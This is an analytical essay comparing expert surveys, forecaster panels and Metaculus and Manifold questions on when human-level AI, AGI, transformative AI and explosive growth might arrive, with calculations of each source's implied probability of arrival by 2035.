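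Only the HLMI question included the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who feared a war or a collapse in research funding could account for that risk in their answer about occupations but not in their answer about tasks. For the condition alone to explain the difference between 28 percent and 9 percent for 2035, respondents would need to expect a major disruption with a probability of about two in three and to think that it would rule out full automation by then. Some may have, but the condition can hardly account for most of the gap.

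Lastly, respondents may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues misread the question in the same way. The mistake is easy to make because people usually call an occupation automated once machines have replaced its workers.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the occupation version as a whole produced later dates than the task version. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the wording, the questions about single jobs and the missing condition about disruption, because those three differences always appeared together. Separating them would have required more groups, such as one that forecast FAOL without first considering any particular job and another that forecast it with the condition included. Even then, detecting misreadings would have required asking respondents what they had pictured.

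### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two answer formats make up a second, cleaner experiment, because only the form of the answer changes, not the milestone. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

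Changing the format doubled the wait, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use these medians. The effect is smaller around the ten percent threshold. In the raw answers that Adamczewski reports, the median respondent who named years put a 10 percent chance of HLMI 5 years away, in 2028. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer was 10 percent at 10 years, or 2033. For FAOL, the ten percent date was 40 years away (2063) when respondents named years and 50 years away (2073) when they gave probabilities. Changing the format moved the ten percent date by five or ten years, while changing from tasks to occupations moved it by 35 or 40. Under both formats, HLMI reaches ten percent before the end of 2035 and FAOL does not.

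The respondents' backgrounds affected their forecasts less than the questions did. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. That gap is smaller than the effect of the answer format and much smaller than the 69 years between the two milestones.

Grace and colleagues treat such sensitivity as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since a seemingly unimportant change of wording shouldn't move a considered estimate much. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating that pace gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This slightly supports the task forecast, but a researcher's own area of AI is much narrower than all human work, and the slowest area would set the date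 for HLMI.

### Three rounds of the survey

In 2016 and 2022, Grace and colleagues had asked nearly the same questions of researchers who had published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 they added researchers from four more venues, whose opinions were similar.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
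| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap between the 50 percent dates exceeds sixty years in every round, so it can't be an accident of one sample. In every round, the probability by the deadline is also above ten percent for one milestone and below it for the other, though only just in 2016. If the deadline were 2036, the 2016 respondents as a group would have given both milestones at least a ten percent chance.

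Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The ten percent dates moved only 2 and 13 years earlier, so someone who follows only those dates would have learned much less from the 2023 round than someone who follows the medians. Both ten percent dates are still slightly later than in 2016.

### AI researchers and what might follow HLMI

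Automating one of the four jobs, AI researcher, is similar to the milestone of automating AI research. AI Impacts reported that respondents in 2023 expected full automation of this job to be possible 25 years earlier than respondents in 2022 had. It was also the only one of the four jobs whose date had moved earlier since 2016. The forecast was still distant, however, and in their chart of 50 percent dates, Grace and colleagues plot AI researchers on the long-range scale, which extends past 2100, with surgeons and the great unsolved problems of mathematics. They plot truck drivers and retail salespeople on the near-term scale. Respondents were more likely to skip the question about when their own profession would be automated than any other question in the survey, although about 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

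The same researchers expected parts of their work to be automated sooner. They gave a 50% chance that AI could replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference without further human help by about 2035, and the same chance that it could conduct a new study and write it up to that standard by about 2042. Whether the probability of automated AI research by 2035 exceeds ten percent in this survey therefore depends on how much of the job has to be automated. If replicating published work were enough, the probability would be well above ten percent.

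Respondents also estimated what would happen once HLMI existed. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. These answers have changed very little since 2016, even though the predicted date of HLMI has moved.

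Combining these estimates with the task forecast gives a rough figure for 2035. Suppose the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress rises steadily from zero when HLMI arrives to 20 percent after two years, and then steadily to 80 percent after thirty. Averaging over possible arrival dates for HLMI gives about an 8 percent chance of such a speed-up by the end of 2035. The exact number is not very reliable, because the calculation mixes averages and medians from different groups of respondents. But it shows how people can give HLMI a probability nearly three times the threshold and still give its most dramatic consequence a probability slightly below it. Faster technological progress would also not necessarily mean that the world economy was growing by 30 percent a year.

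### Mathematics as a check on the forecasts

Respondents also estimated when AI could do 39 narrower tasks, and expected most to become feasible within a decade. They expected solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics to take the longest, giving it a 50 percent chance within 27 years, or by around 2050. The question's examples included the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026, three years after the survey.

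The task required the system to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", so whether the proof strictly qualifies depends on how much people contributed to it. One early success also doesn't refute a 50 percent date. If the chance of success were the same every year and reached a total of 50 percent after 27 years, it would be about 7 percent over the first three. Forecasters who cover 39 tasks should expect a few surprises of that size. This one is more telling because respondents had ranked the task as the hardest of all. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or settle a famous conjecture.

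Later forecasters were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to. That condition is easier to meet, and the experts had seen two more years of progress. The error also fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

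The 2023 figures for 2035 are probably too low for milestones that consist of intellectual work. HLMI and FAOL are harder to judge because they require AI to be capable of *every* task or occupation, so their dates depend on whichever comes last. Respondents thought it would take 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not bring that date forward. Such a proof may matter more for FAOL. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, their most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 mentions, followed by jobs in the sciences, with 77. Anyone who dated FAOL by assuming that mathematicians would be automated last now has a reason to choose an earlier date, unless they can think of another occupation that would take longer.

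The forecast of a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 can't be scored in the same way. Machines still can't do every task at the end of 2026, and if that remains true through 2027, the outcome will be the one respondents considered 90 percent likely.

### Later surveys

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between tasks and occupations. Katja Grace led a fourth round in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal version of the 2023 paper, published three months later, covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the 2024 results still seem to be unpublished.

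Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That finding does not cover when they expect any milestone, so the most recent paired forecasts for HLMI and FAOL date from October 2023, before the period in which Todd found that experts had underestimated the pace of progress.

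## Expert and superforecaster panels asked about several milestones

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts than the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys the panel about once a month. In the 2023 survey, each random group was asked about either tasks or occupations, but LEAP's members answer questions about several milestones in the same wave, so their answers show how much the same people's forecasts differ between milestones.

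### The panel

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts in 2025, choosing people policymakers would likely consult: widely cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

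The experts are not a random sample of any profession, so their forecasts can't be assumed to represent those of AI researchers in general. The mix of professions seems to matter little, though, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Individuals disagreed much more than these groups did, which accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

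*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered AGI and the overall impact of AI on society.

### AGI in Wave 8

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the years in which they expected that agreement, assuming it came at all. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to meet two conditions:

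- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is a higher standard of skill, because an AI that did better than nine out of ten accountants could still be worse than the best one. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit and the requirement that the panel agree. The calculations below use the fuller definition, which the institute gives alongside the results.

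The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median forecasts were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The overall probability for 2039 is therefore roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The same multiplication gives 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The median forecast of 2050 in the institute's heading assumes that the panel agrees this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

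These products are approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately. For example, if three experts gave agreement this century chances of 60, 80 and 95 percent, and gave it chances of 25, 10 and 60 percent of coming by 2039 if it came at all, the medians would be 80 and 25 percent, which multiply to 20 percent. But the experts' own probabilities of agreement by 2039 would be 15, 8 and 57 percent, with a median of 15 percent.

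### From 2039 back to 2035

The published figures don't show how the probability builds up before 2039. A simple set of curves starts at zero at the end of 2026 and reaches 20 percent 13 years later. Nine of those years will have passed by the end of 2035, so

F(2035) = 0.20 × (9/13)^k

With k = 1, every year adds the same amount of probability. With a larger k, more of it comes in the later years.

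Another approach uses all three dates. A Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for waiting times, passes almost exactly through the points for 2039, 2050 and 2065:

F(t) = 0.80 × [1 − exp(−(t/31)^1.43)]

Here t is the number of years after the end of 2026.

| Shape of the curve | Agreed AGI by the end of 2035 | Agreed AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount added each year (k = 1) | 13.8% | 15.4% |
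| Weibull curve through all three dates | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| More added in later years (k = 2) | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Much more added in later years (k = 3) | 6.6% | 9.1% |

The results include decimals only because they are so close to the ten percent threshold. The probability for 2035 falls below ten percent when k is above about 1.9. The Weibull curve is some evidence that the panel's forecast is slightly above ten percent, but a different curve could fit the same three dates and rise later. With k = 2, moving the deadline to 2036 raises the probability above ten percent.

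### Impact on the Technological Richter Scale

In the same wave, panelists forecast AI's net impact on human society by the end of 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, which ranks technologies by impact, with each level far greater than the one below. Credit cards and social media are at Level 7, "technology of the decade". The average probabilities for the three highest levels were as follows.

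| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 9 resembles TAI in Karnofsky's sense, since he used two of its three examples. The panel's closest equivalent to a TAI forecast is the combined probability of Levels 9 and 10, which is 35 percent for the experts and 31.5 percent for the superforecasters. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the experts' figure was 32 percent.

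Superforecasters raised their estimates more than experts did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" nine months later.

Applying the curves used for AGI to the 35 percent chance of an impact at Level 9 or above by 2040 gives a 2035 estimate of 22.5 percent with k = 1, 14.5 percent with k = 2 and 9.3 percent with k = 3. The chance by the end of 2035 is therefore at least ten percent unless most of the probability comes very late. Level 10 alone has an 11 percent chance by 2040, which falls to about 7 percent by 2035 even with k = 1. Whether the panel's forecasts imply a ten percent chance of a transformation by 2035 thus depends on whether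 the comparison is with the Industrial Revolution or with the rise of humans.

### Why impact came out more likely than AGI

The experts seem to think a world-changing impact by 2040 is much more likely than agreed AGI by 2039. The extra year explains little of the gap, since on the Weibull curve, agreed AGI has only a 22 percent probability by the end of 2040.

Much of the gap could come from how the institute combined the answers. It reports medians for AGI but averages for the Richter scale, so that the probabilities for all levels add up to 100 percent. Suppose five experts put the chance of an impact at Level 9 or above at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. Their average would be 35 percent and their median 20 percent. The panel's members disagree widely, so a few high estimates could easily have raised the real average too.

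Even if the gap is real, the two forecasts don't contradict each other, because AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. If AGI has a 22 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2040 and always brings an impact at Level 9 or above by then, the chance of such an impact if AGI doesn't arrive must be about 17 percent for the overall chance to be 35 percent. If AGI brings such an impact by then only half the time, that figure rises to about 31 percent. Neither figure is absurd, because the definition requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A system that revolutionised medicine and weapons design but remained a mediocre judge would not qualify.

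The scale is also vague. The institute told panelists that it would never resolve the question because the answer is "inherently subjective". Murphy and colleagues gave the printing press as an example of Level 9 in their summary, but panelists did not see that example. A panelist who expects AI to matter about as much as the printing press predicts a much smaller change than Karnofsky did. The 35 percent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of TAI by 2040. The comparison with AGI is also weak evidence that experts expect AI to transform society before it can do most intellectual work.

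### The "rapid progress" question

LEAP's first wave included a question about how far AI would have progressed by the end of 2030, for which panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers, and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. It can outperform any freelance programmer and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home. The scenario concerns capability rather than adoption, and the computing costs no more than a professional's salary in 2025.

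The rapid scenario includes physical work, which the Wave 8 definition of AGI leaves out, and allows a lower cost. But panelists only had to consider which of the three scenarios would fit best, so the rapid scenario could be the best fit even if AI fell short of parts of its description.

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, compared with 28 percent for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23 percent as the chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario, and Gizmodo presented it as experts' odds of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

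The post distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90 percent of the time if it happens, and to declare it wrongly 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

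0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361

or about 36 percent. The mistaken verdicts raise the total because she thinks rapid progress will probably not happen, which leaves many more chances for a false alarm than for a missed one.

Forecasting the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" requires another calculation. Suppose 49 of a panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would if it were slow. The same expert would then expect an average of about 21 people, or 37 percent of the panel (titotal gives 35), to choose it. That would be her best answer if the institute scored forecasts by squared error, as titotal understands it did. Under a rule based on absolute error, she should name the more likely outcome, 13 people. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" regardless, should have answered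 23 percent.

After the criticism, the institute corrected the report in three places so that it described a predicted share of panelists. It also defended the question, arguing that it can compare a predicted vote with the actual vote in 2030, whereas nobody can score a private belief about the pace of progress. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, added that the question separates stubborn panelists' own opinions from what they think their peers will say. In titotal's view, a single number can't separate the two, because a forecast of 50 percent could come from someone who is unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

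Many respondents probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The scenarios ran to several pages with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The correction therefore fixes the report, but we still can't tell what the panelists believed. A better survey would, as titotal recommends, ask for both a plain probability and a prediction that the institute can score.

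Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option to choose, and the three descriptions may have biased answers towards faster scenarios.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for the probability of a majority, not for a share of votes. However, it still asks forecasters to predict the panel's verdict rather than the arrival of AGI itself. Suppose AGI had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, and the panel had a 90 percent chance of recognising it if it had arrived and a 10 percent chance of wrongly declaring it if it had not. The chance that the panel would declare AGI would then be 26 percent. If the panel took years to agree, that probability would be lower.

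Wave 8 also included a question about when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the institute's article on the wave gives no date for it. In later waves, panelists made forecasts conditional on the scenarios. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they estimated various dangers under slow and rapid progress. Panelists could therefore say what they think would follow from rapid progress without having to predict a vote.

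In one of those conditional forecasts, experts did not expect rapid AI progress to bring explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if progress by 2030 was rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. Even 10 percent growth is a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth, though the forecast leaves out developing countries. Economists in a separate survey gave similarly modest growth forecasts for the rapid scenario.

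### Questions about AI research

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of things that might accompany the automation of this work, such as coding ability, hiring and company valuations. Panelists did not forecast when the work would be automated.

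The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey's close, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030, scoring 33 percent on the problems from one quarter of the year. That set was small, as a reader of the article pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three.

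Panelists also estimated when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Both groups therefore put it above 50 percent by the end of 2035, many years before their median dates for AGI. Such companies would probably need AI to do a lot of skilled work. But investors could also overvalue them, and the companies might not do any AI research, so the forecast can't be used as a probability of automated research.

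METR (2025) and the institute asked about something closer to the milestone in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely automated research was to accelerate AI progress, given several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. These conditional probabilities can help show what would follow from automated research, but they don't estimate when it will arrive.

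Wave 8 returned to the subject by asking about METR's task horizons, this time requiring an 80 percent success rate. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that experts expected by the end of the year had already happened with more than seven months left. Panelists might well give earlier dates for AGI today.

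### The 2022 tournament

In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting a range of catastrophic risks, working in teams and trying to persuade one another. For AGI, they estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the following median probabilities.

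| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered. Drawing a straight line between their 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives a probability by 2035 of about 6 percent for the superforecasters and about 14 percent for the experts. Assuming the probability grows by the same proportion each year instead gives about 2 and 6 percent. Only the experts' straight-line estimate is above 10 percent.

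The superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance by 2035, and a 50 percent chance by 2060, that an AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges tried to tell it from a human. The experts gave a 5 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2046. Linear interpolation between the experts' two dates gives about 21 percent by 2035, so the two groups were clearly on opposite sides of the threshold.

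A follow-up survey used other definitions and offered no rewards for accuracy. Superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that brought about a comparably profound transformation. They had given a higher probability to Bostrom's announcement coming by 2050. They may have expected him to apply a lower standard, but the difference could also reflect who responded, since more than twice as many superforecasters answered the follow-up question.

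When the survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeded its earlier peak by more than 15 percent, the superforecasters' probability of TAI by 2070 fell to 3.8 percent. Elsewhere in the survey, they gave the same growth a 3 percent chance by 2100. The experts were more inconsistent, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for the later date can't be lower. Calling the event "transformative AI" apparently made it seem more likely, much as adding an invasion of Poland to a scenario made the scenario seem more likely to the analysts in Istanbul.

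*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters also gave their estimates of 1 percent for 2030 and 5 percent for 2035 before ChatGPT was released. By 2026, the superforecasters' median year for agreed AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

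## Forecasts of AGI defined by tests

The four tests that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance by 2035 come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone. Since 2020 Metaculus has run two questions about AGI, one on "weakly general AI" and a harder one on "general AI". Each lists tests that a single AI system must pass. A few well-documented demonstrations could settle both questions, because neither list includes jobs, economic statistics or a panel's verdict.

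### The two lists of tests

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), uses tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires only that at least some humans can pass its tests, according to the criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Both include a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

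| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award, in text only | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | The 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | An average of at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) |
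| Reasoning or coding | Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark |
| Action | Learning an Atari game from 1984, Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

AI may already have passed most of the tests on the weaker list. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a tally that the business school professor Ethan Mollick shared in March 2026. According to the tally, GPT-3 passed the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which leaves only the Atari game. The question requires one system to pass every test, but a single newer model could probably pass the three that these models passed separately.

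The question's detailed conditions are a bigger obstacle. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more. The question also relies on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. Specialised programs have explored all of Montezuma's Revenge, but only after far more practice than the question allows, and AI companies have little reason to make a chatbot learn the game. The question could therefore stay open because nobody has run an old test under the required conditions.

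The harder list includes MMLU, on which leading models have scored above 90 percent since 2024. It also includes APPS, a coding benchmark from 2021. Developers rarely report APPS scores any more, although AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. The two-hour conversation is harder to arrange. Someone has to recruit capable judges, and developers have to teach the machine to hide that it knows more and answers faster than any person, which few want to do. Assembling the model car requires a robot, but one success is enough, so a robot that fails nine times out of ten could still meet the condition.

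### What Metaculus forecasters expect

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The forecast probability of arrival by the end of 2035 was therefore above 75 percent. The probability that it has not arrived halves in the 26 months between the median and the 75 percent date. If it kept halving at that rate, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 would be about 97 percent. Forecasts usually have longer tails than that, so the forecast's actual figure is probably somewhat lower.

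More readings are available for general AI. The estimates in the last column below are linearly interpolated between the median and the 75 percent date. They are probably slightly too low, because forecasters usually put more probability in the earlier part of such an interval.

| Reading | Median for general AI | Middle half of the distribution | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | about 68% |
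| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 55% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | about 59% |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 72% |

Metaculus's most recent median, from after 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030. If the distribution has shifted earlier since July without changing shape, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is now about 74 percent.

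In less than two years, the median date moved three years later and then back. Most of the return happened between June and July 2026, when Metaculus forecasters also moved their date for weakly general AI more than nine months earlier. Throughout this period, the date for a 25 percent chance of general AI stayed before 2030, so the forecast probability of general AI by 2035 never came near the ten percent threshold.

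The tournament's superforecasters were far below Metaculus in 2022, although they were forecasting the same tests. So was Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, which gave about 28 percent by 2030 when asked in 2023, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts. The definition can't explain such large differences. Part of the reason is that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. Another part is who the forecasters are, as 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus and Samotsvety both attract people unusually interested in AI.

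LEAP's experts put the probability of agreed AGI by 2035 at around ten percent. They were forecasting performance at work rather than on a list of tests. The Metaculus crowd is a different group of forecasters and used a different definition, so comparing the two forecasts can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between them.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money prediction market that uses the Metaculus criteria. Its expected date is 2036, years later than the Metaculus median. An expected date is an average, so even a small chance of arrival near the end of the century makes it much later. Traders and Metaculus forecasters might therefore disagree by much less than the difference between the two dates.

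### Tests that are too easy or too hard

80,000 Hours criticises the harder list as both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do remote jobs or scientific research years before it could build a model car. It is also too lax because nothing on the list requires long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

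The two faults push the forecast in opposite directions. Let G stand for general ability by 2035 and T for passing the tests by then:

P(T) = P(G) × P(T|G) + P(not G) × P(T|not G)

An overly strict test lowers P(T|G), because a generally able system may fail for an irrelevant reason. An overly lax test raises P(T|not G). Take a forecaster who gives general ability a 50 percent chance. She thinks a generally able system would pass in time with a probability of 70 percent, and that something less able would pass with a probability of 30 percent if general ability had not arrived. Then

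P(T) = 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.50

The tests are an imperfect substitute for general ability, even though her forecasts for the two are the same. In 15 of 100 futures, a system passes the tests without having general ability, and in another 15, general ability arrives but no system passes the tests.

Repairing only one fault would make her two forecasts differ, even if her opinion about AI stayed the same. If Metaculus dropped the model car, and this raised the chance that a generally able system passes to 95 percent and changed nothing else, her probability of a pass would rise to 62.5 percent. If Metaculus instead kept the car and added a months-long project, and this cut the chance that a system without general ability passes to 5 percent, her probability of a pass would fall to 37.5 percent.

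This assumes that forecasters read the criteria. Some may instead go by the headline and give the date when they expect something they would call AGI. Adding or removing a robotics requirement would hardly change their forecasts, and the Metaculus median would combine these forecasts with others about when a system will meet the listed criteria, such as assembling a model car.

One small market concerns the risk of an undeserved pass. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that its creator would find it absurd to call the winning system AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether the system has any basic limitation that would stop it from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. That leaves at most a 24 percent chance that the first system to pass would deserve the name. Multiplying this by the July figure of 72 percent gives

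0.72 × 0.24 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percent for a system that passes by the end of 2035 and also deserves the name. A more general system could also arrive after an undeserving one had passed, so the total for real generality would be higher. The market is tiny and depends on one person's judgment, which makes the 17 percent a rough illustration. It does show that even severe doubt about the tests needn't bring the Metaculus forecast below ten percent.

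### Metaculus on transformative AI and economic growth

Metaculus also has questions about TAI and explosive growth, though far fewer people answer them. Longterm Wiki summarises the milestone in *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) as AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, which is close to Karnofsky's idea but puts more weight on science. In July 2025, the median forecast was June 2037, with a 25 percent chance of arrival by August 2029 and an 11 percent chance of arrival after 2100 or never. By February 2026, the median had moved to May 2040.

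The growth question uses the 130 percent rule for explosive growth. In February 2026, its median forecast was October 2059 and its 25th percentile was August 2038. The range in the last row below comes from the same simple curves used for the LEAP panel, with k between 1 and 3.

| Milestone | Reading | Forecasters | Median | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | July 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2027 | above 75% |
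| General AI | July 2026 | about 1,900 | November 2030 | about 72% |
| TAI | July 2025 | 155 | June 2037 | about 45% |
| Explosive growth | February 2026 | 114 | October 2059 | about 12% to 20% |

This order makes sense if AI passes tests before it affects the world. But the table overstates the gap between general AI and TAI, because the TAI figure is a year older. In October 2025 the estimated probability of general AI was 55 percent, only ten points above the July 2025 figure for TAI.

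The growth figure is close to the one implied by the platform's other forecasts. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58 percent chance of 30 percent growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. If human-level AI means the same as general AI and has a 72 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, explosive growth should have at least a 42 percent chance by the end of 2050. Linear interpolation between the growth question's dates gives about 40 percent by then.

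Forecasts from other questions about growth agree less closely. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, about a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan, gave an 84.4 percent chance that no year before 2043 would meet the 130 percent rule. That leaves a 15.6 percent chance of explosive growth, about half of what the larger question implied in February 2026 for the same deadline. Spreading the 15.6 percent evenly over the years gives between 9 and 10 percent by the end of 2035. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave a 25 percent chance of explosive growth before 2035 in May 2025.

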